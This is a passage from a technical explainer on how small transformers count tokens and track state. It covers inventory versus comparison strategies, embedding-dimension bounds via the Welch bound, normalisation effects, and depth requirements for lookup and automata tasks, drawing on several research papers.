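The model with fixed mixing and 32 neurons is about a fifth smaller than the dot-product model with one neuron. The dot-product model saves 1,333 parameters in the feed-forward layer by comparing tokens, but its two attention matrices have 1,948 more parameters than the fixed table.

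Ordinary softmax attention without an extra token needs the most parameters of the three, because it uses both the matrices that compare letters and one neuron for each letter. An extra token adds one embedding, or 32 parameters, but reduces the number of neurons needed to one, so the total falls from 4,458 parameters to 3,157.

This seems to conflict with the experiments, where the variants that can compare tokens needed fewer parameters for high accuracy. At d = 32 the arithmetic favours fixed mixing, so much of the advantage of comparing tokens must come from models with fewer dimensions than letters, where it has benefits besides needing fewer neurons.

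Which model is smaller also depends on the sequence length, L. The fixed table has L² entries, while the attention matrices are the same size for any length. Each neuron also needs a weight for every possible answer. If the number of possible answers grows with the length, fixed mixing with 32 neurons becomes larger than the dot-product model with one neuron once sequences have 21 tokens.

A model's parameter count is only a rough guide to how much its mechanism has to store. In the constructions that compare tokens, each attention matrix only rescales its input, so a single number would describe it. The fixed table likewise contains the same value 100 times. The inventory's 32 sets of weights, however, have to match 32 different embeddings. A model with fixed mixing can therefore have fewer parameters and still store more information specific to the alphabet.

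### When a model has room for both

A model that can count with one neuron can still use that method when it has 32. When d and p are both at least T, the dot-product variant without softmax and both variants with an extra token can therefore implement either strategy. Behrens and colleagues looked for evidence of which one training tends to produce.

The dot-product variant without softmax reached 100% accuracy with few neurons, but its best result fell to about 99% when the number of neurons, p, reached the size of the alphabet. The two strategies may interfere with each other once both are possible, or wider models may have been slightly harder to train with the same settings. Each figure is the best of five runs, so a difference of one percentage point isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

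The other evidence comes from the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layer. Its singular values describe how strongly the matrix responds along each of its independent directions. A layer that holds an inventory of 32 letters should respond strongly along 32 directions and more weakly along any others, whereas relation-based counting needs only one direction.

Behrens and colleagues computed these values for all models with 32 letters, d and p of at least 32, and an accuracy of at least 99%. In the variants that can only count by inventory, the values dropped visibly after the 32nd, as expected from the construction. In the variants that can do both, the drop was less marked, but some models, including some with softmax and the extra token, had nearly the same profile as the inventory-only models.

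Those exceptions suggest, but don't prove, that training can lead the same architecture to different mechanisms or a mixture of the two. Singular values show which directions the layer can respond to, but not whether its answers depend on them. A model might contain a usable inventory and still get its counts from the extra token. The opposite error is also possible, because directions that don't affect the answers can keep some of their random starting values and hide a drop in the singular values.

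Behrens and colleagues therefore left open whether a model with enough neurons to count by inventory tends to do so. They mostly inspected weights and responses rather than altering parts of a working model. Switching off selected neurons could help answer the question. In a model that counts purely by inventory, switching off the neurons that respond to B should disrupt the counts of B but not those of other letters. In a model that counts by comparison, the neurons measure a direction common to all letters, so switching some off should affect the counts of every letter. A model that blends the two methods would show an effect between these. In a talk in August 2025, Behrens still listed parallel and competing mechanisms among the open questions.

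## Counting with fewer embedding dimensions than tokens

Both ways of counting have so far relied on giving each letter its own direction, which takes at least as many dimensions as there are letters. Yehudai and colleagues point out that language models' vocabularies are far larger than their embedding dimensions, which are a few thousand at most. Yet some of the histogram models that Behrens and colleagues trained counted almost perfectly with d well below 32, so a separate direction for each letter can't be strictly necessary.

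### How overlap corrupts a count

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular. If there are more than d letters, at least one pair of embeddings must have a nonzero dot product. For embeddings of length 1, this dot product is their overlap.

When two letters' embeddings overlap, the model partly counts one letter as the other. In inventory-based counting, the neuron for B measures how much of B's embedding the average contains. Suppose D's embedding overlaps with B's by 0.2. After multiplying by the sequence length, each B in [A, B, D, D, B, B] contributes 1 and each D contributes 0.2, so the total is 3.4, which still rounds to the correct count of 3. With three Bs and seven Ds, the total is 4.4 and the model incorrectly answers 4.

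The model can tolerate some error because every answer is a whole number. It is always right if, for every k, the highest value that k copies of a letter can produce is below the lowest value that k + 1 copies can produce. The boundary between the two answers can then go anywhere in the gap. Longer sequences make it harder to keep these values apart, because more of the other letters can add errors.

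The last set of weights can correct an error that depends only on the count. For example, if three letters are embedded as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, every pair overlaps by −0.5. A letter that appears k times in a sequence of length L then gives k − 0.5 × (L − k), whichever other letters are present. Overlaps that differ between pairs cause problems because the same count then gives different values depending on the other letters.

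### Mutual coherence and the Welch bound

The mutual coherence M of a set of embeddings, all of length 1, is the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring the sign. It is 0 if all the embeddings are perpendicular, and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, gives a minimum for M when T vectors share d dimensions:

```
M  ≥  √( (T − d) / (d × (T − 1)) )
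```

For the three letters in a plane, this gives √(1/4) = 0.5, so no other arrangement has a lower mutual coherence. For an alphabet of 32, the minimum rises slowly at first:

| d | Lowest possible M for T = 32 |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0 |
| 31 | 0.032 |
| 29 | 0.058 |
| 16 | 0.180 |
| 12 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.311 |

The bound rules out lower values, but a set of vectors that reaches the bound may not exist. For many combinations of T and d, nobody has found one.

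### Deriving a threshold

We can calculate how many dimensions a construction needs by combining the tolerance for errors with the Welch bound. In the simplest case, attention weights all positions equally (fixed mixing) and there is one neuron per letter.

If a letter occurs k times, the other L − k positions each add an error between −M and M. The value for the count therefore lies between these limits:

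```
lowest:    k − (L − k) × M
highest:   k + (L − k) × M
```

The highest value for k has to stay below the lowest value for k + 1:

```
k + (L − k) × M  <  k + 1 − (L − k − 1) × M
              M  <  1 / (2 × (L − k) − 1)
```

This condition is strictest for k = 1, when the letter has the most other letters around it. It then becomes M < 1/(2L − 3), or M < 1/17 for L = 10. At M = 1/17, the measurement can be as high as 1 + 9/17 for one copy and as low as 2 − 8/17 for two copies, and both equal 26/17.

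The neurons for all other letters must also stay inactive, which requires M to be at most 1/(L + 1), or 1/11. The letter's own neuron must not fall below zero, which requires M to be at most 1/(L − 1), or 1/9. Both limits are weaker than the limit of 1/17.

The last step is to find the smallest d for which the Welch bound permits such a low M. Squaring both sides and solving for d gives:

```
(T − d) / (d × (T − 1))  <  1 / (2L − 3)²
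                      d  >  T × (2L − 3)² / (T − 1 + (2L − 3)²)
```

For T = 32 and L = 10, the right-hand side is 9,248/320 = 28.9, so the construction needs at least 29 dimensions when rounding is allowed, which is at most three fewer than the 32 it needs otherwise.

### Why comparing tokens helps

Behrens and colleagues derived similar thresholds for the other variants. The last column of the table below gives the total parameter count, including embeddings, at each threshold.

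| Mixing | p | Formula for d (rounded up) | d for T = 32, L = 10 | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | T | T(2L − 3)² / (T − 1 + (2L − 3)²) | 29 | 2,318 |
| Dot product, no softmax | 1 | the same, plus 1 | 30 | 2,811 |
| Dot product, no softmax | T | T(L − 1) / (T + L − 2) | 8 | 1,002 |
| Dot product, softmax, extra token | 1 | log₂(T + 1), rounded up, plus 2 | 8 | 421 |
| Dot product, softmax, no extra token | T | log₂(T + 1), rounded up, plus 2 | 8 | 1,002 |

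(In their text, Behrens and colleagues give 7 wherever the table has 8. Their formulas give 7.2, which rounds up to 8, and 6 + 2 = 8.)

With a single neuron and no softmax, the tolerance is the same as for fixed mixing. The overlaps change the attention weight at each position by up to M, and the neuron adds up these weights. The extra dimension holds the direction that all letters share.

With one neuron per letter, the dot product reduces the error. A letter that overlaps with B by 0.25 gets 0.25 times the attention weight of a B, and B's neuron then measures 0.25 of that letter's embedding, so the letter adds 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, to the count. In general, the error per position is at most M² and never negative, so M only has to stay below 1/√(L − 1), which is 1/3 for L = 10. The model combines the two strategies by comparing the tokens in both attention and the feed-forward layer.

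In the previous parameter counts, where d = T, fixed mixing appeared to need fewer parameters than comparing tokens. With fewer dimensions, comparing tokens needs fewer parameters than fixed mixing, because the embedding table and the attention matrices both shrink.

These thresholds apply to particular constructions, and only if suitable vectors exist. Behrens and colleagues couldn't find any for d = 29 or 30. They do exist for d = 31, because 32 unit vectors can be arranged so that every pair has a dot product of −1/31. For the dot product with p = T, Behrens and colleagues built a working model with d = 12 and 1,418 parameters. Its embeddings have a mutual coherence of 0.299, which is under the limit of 1/3 but well above the Welch minimum of 0.232 for 12 dimensions, so there may be room for improvement.

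### Softmax and very small embeddings

Softmax can suppress the errors almost completely, because it turns a modest difference between scores into a large ratio between weights. The embeddings then only have to differ from each other, rather than be nearly perpendicular.

For the variant with an extra token, Behrens and colleagues number the letters, write each number in binary, and scale each resulting vector to length 1. Before scaling, for example, letters 30 and 31 are 011110 and 011111. One further dimension gives the extra token the same score with every letter, and another marks the extra token so that a single neuron can read its share of attention.

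The overlap between letters 30 and 31 is 0.894, the largest in the alphabet. If the model multiplies all scores by 21, a matching letter scores 21 and this similar letter scores about 18.8. After softmax, the similar letter has 0.11 times the weight of a matching one. Nine such letters together have slightly less weight than one additional match, so the model can't confuse a count of 1 with a count of 2. Higher counts leave fewer positions for other letters, so the risk of confusion is lower.

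The formula for d doesn't contain L, but the multiplier has to grow with L, because more wrong letters can add up.

The same idea works with only four dimensions. The letters then lie along a quarter circle in two of them, and neighbouring letters overlap by up to 0.9995. The multiplier has to be about 4,500, which gives a matching letter a score of 4,500 and its neighbour a score of 4,497.8. In a common 16-bit number format, values of this size are 4 apart, so the format can't accurately represent the difference between these scores. Doubling the alphabet roughly quadruples the required multiplier.

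Behrens and colleagues coded this model by hand for T = 32 and L = 10, but none of their training runs produced a perfect solution at such a small size. They suspect the required precision makes such a solution hard to learn.

For softmax without an extra token, the proof is a short sketch that refers back to the binary construction and leaves one difficulty unresolved. As the multiplier grows, the matching letters' share of attention approaches 1 regardless of the count, so a larger multiplier removes information about the count as well as the errors. The extra token avoids this because its share stays close to 1/(k + 1), which depends on the count k. The evidence for the variant without the extra token therefore comes mainly from training.

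### What training finds below d = T

Trained models broadly follow these predictions. The dot-product variants with softmax reached high accuracy at the smallest embedding dimensions, and Behrens and colleagues report a close match between their formula and the smallest successful models. The match can't be exact, because they trained models with d = 6 and d = 8 but not d = 7. The threshold of 29 is even harder to check, since their grid skips from 23 to 32.

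When d was too small, models with the dot product, no softmax and p = 32 tended to count too high. This also fits the theory, because every error in the construction is a square and can only raise the count.

Training also arranges the embeddings. When Behrens and colleagues froze them at their random starting values, models with d below T did worse, especially those with softmax and the extra token. Models with softmax and the extra token also varied most in accuracy between runs when both d and p were below T. A second layer slightly extended the range of perfect solutions but didn't change the overall pattern.

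Changing the alphabet to 15 or 64 letters gave results largely consistent with the theory. For these sizes, the formula gives 15 and 53 dimensions respectively for fixed mixing, and 6 and 9 for softmax with the extra token. Longer sequences lowered accuracy, slightly at L = 15 compared with L = 10 and much more at L = 30, even at model sizes where a perfect solution exists. The formulas explain part of this drop, because with 32 letters and L = 30, fixed mixing needs all 32 dimensions and the dot product with p = T needs 16 instead of 8. They can't explain the failures in larger models, which Behrens and colleagues attribute to harder optimisation. These models had the same training budget as before and far more possible inputs to cover.

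### The case for a limit at d = T

Yehudai and colleagues are more pessimistic about small embeddings. They prove that their Histogram solution for counting the last token (inventory-based counting with equal attention weights) fails when T is at least 2d. For any choice of embeddings, some inputs then give an error of at least 0.25 × √L.

The proof uses the Welch bound. When T = 2d, the embeddings of at least one pair of tokens overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). If a sequence of length L is split evenly between those two tokens, this overlap is added to the error in each count L/2 times. With 32 tokens, 16 dimensions and L = 10, the bound gives an overlap of 0.18 and an error of 5 × 0.18 = 0.9, so a count of 5 comes out as 5.9 or 4.1.

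This agrees with the threshold of 29 for fixed mixing. It doesn't contradict the model that succeeds with 12 dimensions, because that model weights tokens by similarity before adding them up. The theorem limits one way of counting and doesn't settle what a transformer can do in general.

A more general limit applies to a different task, where one position has to output the count of the most frequent token. Yehudai and colleagues prove that in a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer of any size, the product of the embedding dimension d, the number of attention heads and the number of bits per value must grow in proportion to T or L, whichever is smaller.

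The proof splits a sequence between two people so that neither half contains a repeated token. The most frequent token then occurs twice if the halves share a token, and once if they don't. Attention adds up contributions position by position, so one person can summarise a whole half in d numbers and a total weight for each head. The other person can use this message to finish the calculation and find out whether the halves share a token. A known theorem about communication shows that finding this out takes about as many bits as there are tokens in a half, so the message can't be much shorter.

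In the histogram task, each position only needs the count of its own letter, so no single vector has to hold all the counts, and four dimensions can be enough. Even in the task of finding the most frequent token, the limit is on total capacity, so more bits per value can make up for fewer dimensions.

Yehudai and colleagues also prove lower bounds on how sensitive a model's output must be to its input. Suppose the model must report the highest count of any token. The answer is 10 for ten copies of token A, but 5 for five copies of A and five of B. If the embeddings of A and B are close together, a small change in the input must therefore cause a large change in the output. For a model that outputs a single number, the required sensitivity grows at least as fast as √L × T^(1/d), where T is the alphabet size and d is the number of embedding dimensions. They prove a similar bound for counting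 one token. The factor T^(1/d) grows with the alphabet size, although their text describes the opposite relationship. It has little effect in a large model, since it is only 1.01 with 100,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions.

Their training experiments are weaker evidence for a limit at d = T. In the 2024 version of the paper, they trained transformers with two layers, four heads and d between 8 and 128, and increased the alphabet size T from 5 to 150. On both tasks, the value of T at which accuracy fell below 80% rose roughly in proportion to d. However, they kept the average count at 10 by making every sequence ten times as long as the alphabet, so a model with 150 tokens had to handle 1,500 positions. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of a larger alphabet from the effect of longer sequences.

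The paper's current version adds a test of finding the most frequent token, with L = 50, three layers, three heads and d of 16, 32 or 64. After 3,000 training steps on about 1.5 million sequences, the models barely beat random guessing even with 16 tokens. In every case d was at least T, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain this. The paper's construction solves the task at d = T, given a feed-forward layer with about T² neurons. Either the layer was too narrow or training failed to find a solution.

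Their models' failure on tokens outside the training alphabet isn't evidence of a limit at d = T either, because untrained embeddings would be useless in any number of dimensions.

### One neuron or a wide layer?

For small d, Yehudai and colleagues propose CountAttend, which counts by comparing tokens. If the counted token appears k times, softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k. A position marker on the last token carries this value to the feed-forward layer, which converts it to k using four neurons for each possible count, or 4L in total. The method works for any T and d, and its attention scores grow only logarithmically with L.

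Yehudai and colleagues also claim that any such layer needs a number of neurons proportional to L, but their proof contains a mistake. One step relies on an inequality that they describe as true for every k, but it fails at k = 10, where it would require 9.0 ≤ 8.26. The required width grows only with √L. Each neuron can add one bend to a line, and a line with bends slightly closer together than the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) stays within half a count of the right answer. For L = 100, that takes about ten neurons instead of 400.

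Behrens and colleagues need only one neuron for what looks like the same task. With softmax and an extra token, their neuron receives a value close to 1/(k + 1), which is no easier to convert into a count than 1/k. They need fewer neurons because their output format is different. Yehudai and colleagues require a single number as output, so the hidden neurons have to produce every change in slope. In the histogram models, the answer is the highest of ten straight-line scores, so it can change nine times without any further neurons. The last set of weights has to be larger instead, because it stores two numbers for each count.

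So the output format explains the discrepancy for softmax attention. Without softmax there is no discrepancy, because the weighted sum rises in equal steps and one neuron can output the count.

### Growing weights and layer normalisation

Large weights can also replace a wide layer. Shaffy and colleagues showed this in October 2026 for the task of counting spaces, using a model that outputs a single number and has no feed-forward layer. If the reference token gets γ times the attention weight of a space or a letter, n spaces among L characters get a share of n/(L + γ). When γ is very large, this share is almost exactly n/γ, which rises by the same amount with each space. For L = 100, a γ of 20,000 keeps the error in the count below one half, but the output weights must then multiply the result by 20,000.

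In general γ has to grow with L². Two vectors can share the magnification, so each has to grow in proportion to L.

Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which the models in the histogram experiments left out. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and rescales the vector to a fixed length. Many versions then multiply each entry by a learned factor, called the gain, and add a learned constant. Shaffy and colleagues calculated how long the longest trained vector has to be for correct rounding, with d held fixed:

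| Normalisation | Required length grows as | Factor from L = 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | L | 10 |
| After attention, no gain | L^1.5 | 32 |
| After attention, learned gain | L^0.75 | 5.6 |
| Before attention, learned gain | L | 10 |
| Before attention, no gain | impossible beyond some L | – |

Normalisation after attention can help even though it discards the length of the vector, which seems to carry the count, because the count survives as an angle. Softmax divides by a total that grows linearly with the number of spaces, while normalisation divides by a length that depends on the square of that number. If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the reference token, softmax attention divides by 10% more and normalisation by only 0.5% more. With normalisation, the steps between successive counts therefore stay nearly equal for longer, and the output needs a magnification of L^1.5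 instead of L². A gain vector can share this magnification with the output vector, which otherwise has to supply all of it.

Normalisation without a gain before attention limits the attention scores, and therefore γ. The length of the longest sequence in which the model can count then grows with e^√d. This limit could matter in a tiny model, but with 4,096 dimensions e^√d is about 10^28.

Trained models matched some of these predictions. Shaffy and colleagues capped the length of every vector in models with d = 16 and measured how far they could count. Without normalisation, the range grew as a power of the cap with exponent 1.00, as predicted. With normalisation after attention and no gain, the exponent was 0.68, close to the predicted 0.67. With a learned gain, it was 1.00 instead of the predicted 1.33, although these models counted at least ten times as far as the others at every cap from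 100 upwards. At the largest cap they reached 10,000, while hand-set weights reach at least 86,535, so the optimiser limited their range.

With any normalisation, giving each count its own score avoids these growing weights, but the output layer then needs about L times as much storage.

### Counting in pretrained language models

The size of the alphabet also affects how accurately language models count. In the 2024 version of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 how often a number occurs in a list. Its errors grew with the number of distinct values in the list, and were larger than on equally long lists with only two distinct values. They later gave Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, lists with at most eight distinct tokens. Its errors grew with list length even when it wrote out its steps. It sometimes miscounted because it added items that weren't in the list.

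A shortage of dimensions is very unlikely to be the main cause, since these models have thousands of dimensions for the few tokens in a list. Instead, the models often seem to lose the count before the output. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat models and found that when a model answered wrongly, a simple linear readout of its internal state still gave the right count 85% to 96% of the time. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traced wrong answers in three small models to late feed-forward layers that overwrite the count. In both studies, longer lists made the prompts longer, so the readouts may have detected prompt length instead of a count.

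In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) retrained only the output weights for nine digits in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose a digit, but was 0% when it could write anything. Adjusting the attention layers instead gave 83% accuracy when the model could write anything.

The closest parallel to the small models is a study of counting in long texts, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It hid records in passages and compared 12 pairs of models or settings, with and without written reasoning. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning fell from 100% for three records to 0% for twenty. In the two models it examined most closely, the internal states for neighbouring counts overlapped, much as they do in a small model with too few dimensions. Written reasoning raised average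 accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, because the models could find the records one at a time and track their progress in the text.

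## Sequence tasks with too few layers

A model that writes out its reasoning can take as many steps as it needs, but one that doesn't is limited to its layers, each of which moves information between positions once. If one step of a task depends on the result of another, a single layer may not be enough, however wide it is. The number of layers is therefore another resource that can be too small for the intended mechanism.

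### Four tasks and the layers they need

In *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, Chen and Zou (2024) designed four short tasks and worked out how many layers each needs.

| Task | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | aa → 1, ab → 4, ba → 6 (every sequence has its own label) | 1 |
| Reasoning | a → 1, b → 2, a → ? (answer 1) | 2 |
| Generalisation | aa, bb and cc → 1; ab, ba and ca → 2 | 2 |
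| Contextual generalisation | aa → 1, ab → 2, bb → ? (answer 1) | 3 are enough |

The paper's names for these tasks somewhat overstate what the tasks involve. "Reasoning" means looking up an answer given earlier in the input. "Generalisation" means recognising a pattern, such as "both tokens are the same", regardless of which tokens appear in it.

The model has no feed-forward layers. Its attention replaces negative scores with zero and uses the rest as attention weights, instead of applying softmax. The embeddings include each token's position, and a final set of weights turns the vector at the last position into one score per answer.

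One layer can memorise because it can have one attention head for each position. Each head copies its token into a separate part of a long vector, so the last position holds the whole sequence. The final weights then store an entry for each sequence. The vector has to get longer as the sequence does.

### Why one layer cannot look up an answer

The lookup task already defeats a single layer with two questions, a and b, and two answers, x and y. Chen and Zou's proof uses these four inputs:

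```
1    a = x   b = y   a =     answer x
2    a = y   b = x   b =     answer x
3    a = y   b = x   a =     answer y
4    a = x   b = y   b =     answer y
```

To answer at the final "=", the model has to identify the question just before it, find the same question earlier, and copy the answer next to it. But the weight that the final "=" gives to the x in input 1 depends only on those two tokens and their positions, so it is the same in input 4, where x is the wrong answer.

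Each answer's score is therefore a sum with one contribution per position. Inputs 1 and 2 together have one x and one y in both third and sixth place, and one a and one b in seventh place, as do inputs 3 and 4. Each answer's scores for inputs 1 and 2 must then add up to the same total as its scores for inputs 3 and 4. A model that gets everything right would need x to have the higher total in the first pair and y in the second, which is impossible. More heads don't help, because each adds its contributions in the same way.

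The same model can still give each of the four inputs its own label. These scores for four labels would work:

```
input 1:    3   1   2   2
input 2:    1   3   2   2
input 3:    2   2   3   1
input 4:    2   2   1   3
```

Each input's own label gets the highest score, and both pairs of rows add up to 4, 4, 4, 4. So the memorisation result covers only sequences that all have different labels, and a single layer of this kind can't store arbitrary answers.

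A feed-forward layer removes the restriction. Four neurons can each read one of these scores and subtract 2, which leaves only the neuron for the current input active. Its outgoing weights can then favour x or y. This is example memorisation, and it needs one neuron for each possible input. With 100 questions, 100 answers and two question-answer pairs per input, there are about 196 million possible inputs.

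A smaller one-layer solution stores pairs instead of whole inputs. Once the heads have copied the input into one vector, a neuron can detect whether "a = x" is the first pair and a is also the final question. Covering every input takes one neuron for each possible pair in each of the two positions, or 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 neurons. Like inventory-based counting, this method stores a list of parts and still works on new sequences.

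With a feed-forward layer, one layer can do the lookup, but it has to be very large. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer has to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do a closely related lookup, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs whatever followed it. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the size of a single layer has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

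### What more layers add

Two layers with one head each are enough for the lookup. The first layer copies each question to the position of its answer, and copies the last question to the final "=". In input 1, the position of x then also contains an a, the position of y contains a b, and the final "=" contains an a. The second layer only has to match the a at the final "=" with the a at x and copy the x.

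Pattern recognition fails in one layer for the same reason as the lookup. Taken together, the sequences aa and bb contain the same tokens in each position as ab and ba, but the two pairs need different labels. With two layers, the first can identify which positions hold the same token, and the second can store a label for each pattern. This solution works for any tokens in the alphabet, but it memorises the list of patterns.

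In Chen and Zou's experiments, one-layer models did no better than guessing on the lookup and pattern tasks, and two-layer models learned both. The attention patterns of the trained two-layer models resembled the constructions. The resemblance is weak evidence about what training produces, because Chen and Zou set the first layer's starting weights to the constructed pattern, as randomly initialised models often struggled even with enough layers.

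The last row of the table is also less certain than the others. Chen and Zou proved that three layers are enough to combine pattern recognition with lookup, but they only observed that two-layer models failed to learn the task, so a shallower construction may exist. For a lookup that has to match the last several tokens, for example, three layers were already known to be enough when *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gave a construction with two.

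### Parity, step by step and in pairs

Chen and Zou suggest that a chain of three lookups could use six layers, two for each. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that many multi-step tasks need far fewer layers than steps. If each step needed its own layers, a transformer could not handle tasks with hundreds of steps.

They studied finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. Parity is one of the simplest examples. The state is 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd, so each 1 flips the state and each 0 leaves it alone. Here is the step-by-step calculation for eight bits, starting from state 0:

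```
input:    1   0   1   1   0   1   0   1
state:    1   1   0   1   1   0   0   1
```

It takes eight steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Combining neighbours in pairs gives the same final answer in three rounds:

```
input:      1   0   1   1   0   1   0   1
round 1:      1       0       1       1
round 2:          1               0
round 3:                  1
```

Each number in the second calculation represents what a stretch of the input does to the state, not the state itself. A 1 means the state flips, and a 0 means it stays the same. Two flips cancel out. The model can combine these changes without knowing the starting state, so it can work on all the pairs at once.

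Parity also has a still shallower solution, which takes a single layer. Attention with equal weights computes the share of 1s, here 5/8, and the feed-forward layer converts this to "odd". However, the feed-forward layer has to store whether each possible count is odd or even, so its width grows with the length of the sequence.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length. This definition includes a table of every possible input, but that would need an exceptionally wide network, so they looked for shortcuts of moderate width. They proved that pairwise combination works for every finite automaton and uses a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. A sequence of 100 tokens takes seven rounds, because six rounds can combine only 64 tokens and seven can combine 128.

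A fixed number of layers is enough at any length for many automata, including parity, that can be built from modular counters and simple memory cells. The automaton that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged can't be built this way. With moderate width and precision, no fixed number of layers is enough for it at every length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

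A shortcut of this kind is an algorithm, though not the step-by-step one that the definition of the task suggests.

### What the first experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens. The models had to give the state at every position. Fresh sequences throughout training, drawn from more than 10^30 possibilities, ruled out a table of examples. The results below are the best and median accuracies of 20 runs, in per cent:

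| Automaton | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a line of nine places | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Turns and flips of a triangle | 27.2 / 26.8 | 100 / 99.6 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Order of five objects | 11.8 / 11.0 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

For every automaton, at least one run at some depth got more than 99% of positions right. Transformers needed 13 layers to reach this level on the automaton that tracks the order of five objects, which fits the theory that this one is among the hardest.

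One layer can compute parity, but the median one-layer model reached only 56.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The depth models needed in training also didn't follow the theory closely. Models needed ten layers to pass 99% when tracking only the even rearrangements of four objects, although a fixed number of layers is enough in theory. They needed seven for the same task with five objects, which has no such solution. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger task may have been easier to learn because its additional states give the model more information during training.

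Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 40 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, then tested them with the share of 1s varied from 5% to 95%. Accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, stayed at 100%.

Their explanation is that the transformers counted the 1s and then converted the count to odd or even. When 95% of the bits are 1s, a typical 40-bit sequence has 38 of them. Under the training distribution, fewer than one in a billion 40-bit sequences has that many or more, so the feed-forward layer would never have learned whether such a count is odd. Consistent with this, accuracy was lower for sequences with rarer counts. It was lowest for small counts, possibly because the models had linked small counts with early positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during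 training improved accuracy on small counts.

On this account, the model has a general method for counting and an incomplete stored list of which counts are odd. Someone who saw only the failures might think the model had memorised individual examples, but it handled new sequences correctly when their counts were familiar.

Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Liu and colleagues prevented both kinds of failure by having the model write out each state before reading the next bit, and by biasing its attention towards recent positions. With both changes, the model learned the step-by-step solution, but it needed one pass for each bit.

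### Which solution trained models use

Liu and colleagues did not determine which shortcuts their models had learned. They looked at some attention patterns but didn't claim that the models matched the constructions.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. They used a million sequences and kept a tenth of them for analysis. Most of the models were versions of Pythia, an open language model, that had already been trained on ordinary text.

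The study compared four candidate algorithms: working step by step, doing everything in a fixed number of layers, combining neighbouring stretches of the sequence, and a hybrid that works out parity first. Parity here means whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects.

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran the model again. At one layer of the new run, they replaced the internal states of the first few positions with those from the original run and checked whether the model gave the original answer again. If a model combines neighbouring stretches, information about the first rearrangement spreads over twice as many positions with each layer, so the number of positions they need to replace to restore the answer should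 grow exponentially with depth.

Li and colleagues found that the models did combine stretches of the sequence, in two ways. Some did so from the start. Others first worked out parity in the early layers, using attention heads that picked out the odd rearrangements, and then combined stretches to find the rest of the answer. A linear readout of the internal states, trained separately for each layer, sorted the models into the same two groups. They found no evidence of step-by-step tracking, or of the fixed-depth solution that exists for three objects. They caution that a model could pass these tests and still differ from the idealised algorithm in its details.

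Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but the hybrids usually failed at shorter lengths than the models that combined stretches from the start. The hybrids still got parity right at lengths where they got the full order wrong.

Which version a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models tended to learn the hybrid when they started from random weights, and the other version when they had already been trained on text. Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which version a model learned. Training a model on parity first reliably produced the hybrid. So depth limits which algorithms a model can learn, but doesn't determine which of them it does learn. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is still an open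 question when training favours fixed-depth shortcuts over the alternatives.

### Separate solutions for separate lengths

A shortcut may also be less general than its description suggests. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) compares how many training examples six-layer transformers and recurrent networks need to learn tasks such as adding up a sequence modulo M. The comparison covers more than 200,000 training runs, with both kinds of model tested on the same range of sequence lengths as in training.

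The number of examples needed depended heavily on how the models gave their answers. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 with M = 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. A model can write these out after reading the whole sequence, so that each total can build on the one before, or it can output each total at the matching input position, as in the experiments of Liu and Li and their colleagues. With M = 5 and sequences of up to 20 numbers, transformers needed about 1,700 examples when they wrote the totals out afterwards and about 2 million when they output each total at its input position.

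Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that training on one length did little to help transformers with other lengths, and sometimes made them worse, while recurrent networks did benefit. They conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length, which would also be a kind of storage, with one entry per length instead of one per example.

This is hard to reconcile with a model that combines stretches in the same way wherever they occur. The findings may differ because Li and colleagues mostly used networks already trained on text. Another possible reason is that the benefit of training at other lengths is only indirect evidence of a model's mechanism.

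More layers don't seem to solve the problem of length. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that running the same layers repeatedly can substantially extend the lengths a transformer handles, while making an ordinary transformer larger brings no comparable gain. The gain from repetition depends on how the input represents operations and positions, and accuracy still falls to nearly chance on much longer sequences. Extra repetitions improved the answers further, so the models seem to be refining them gradually rather than carrying out one step of the algorithm per repetition.

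## Attention by position or by content, depending on the number of examples

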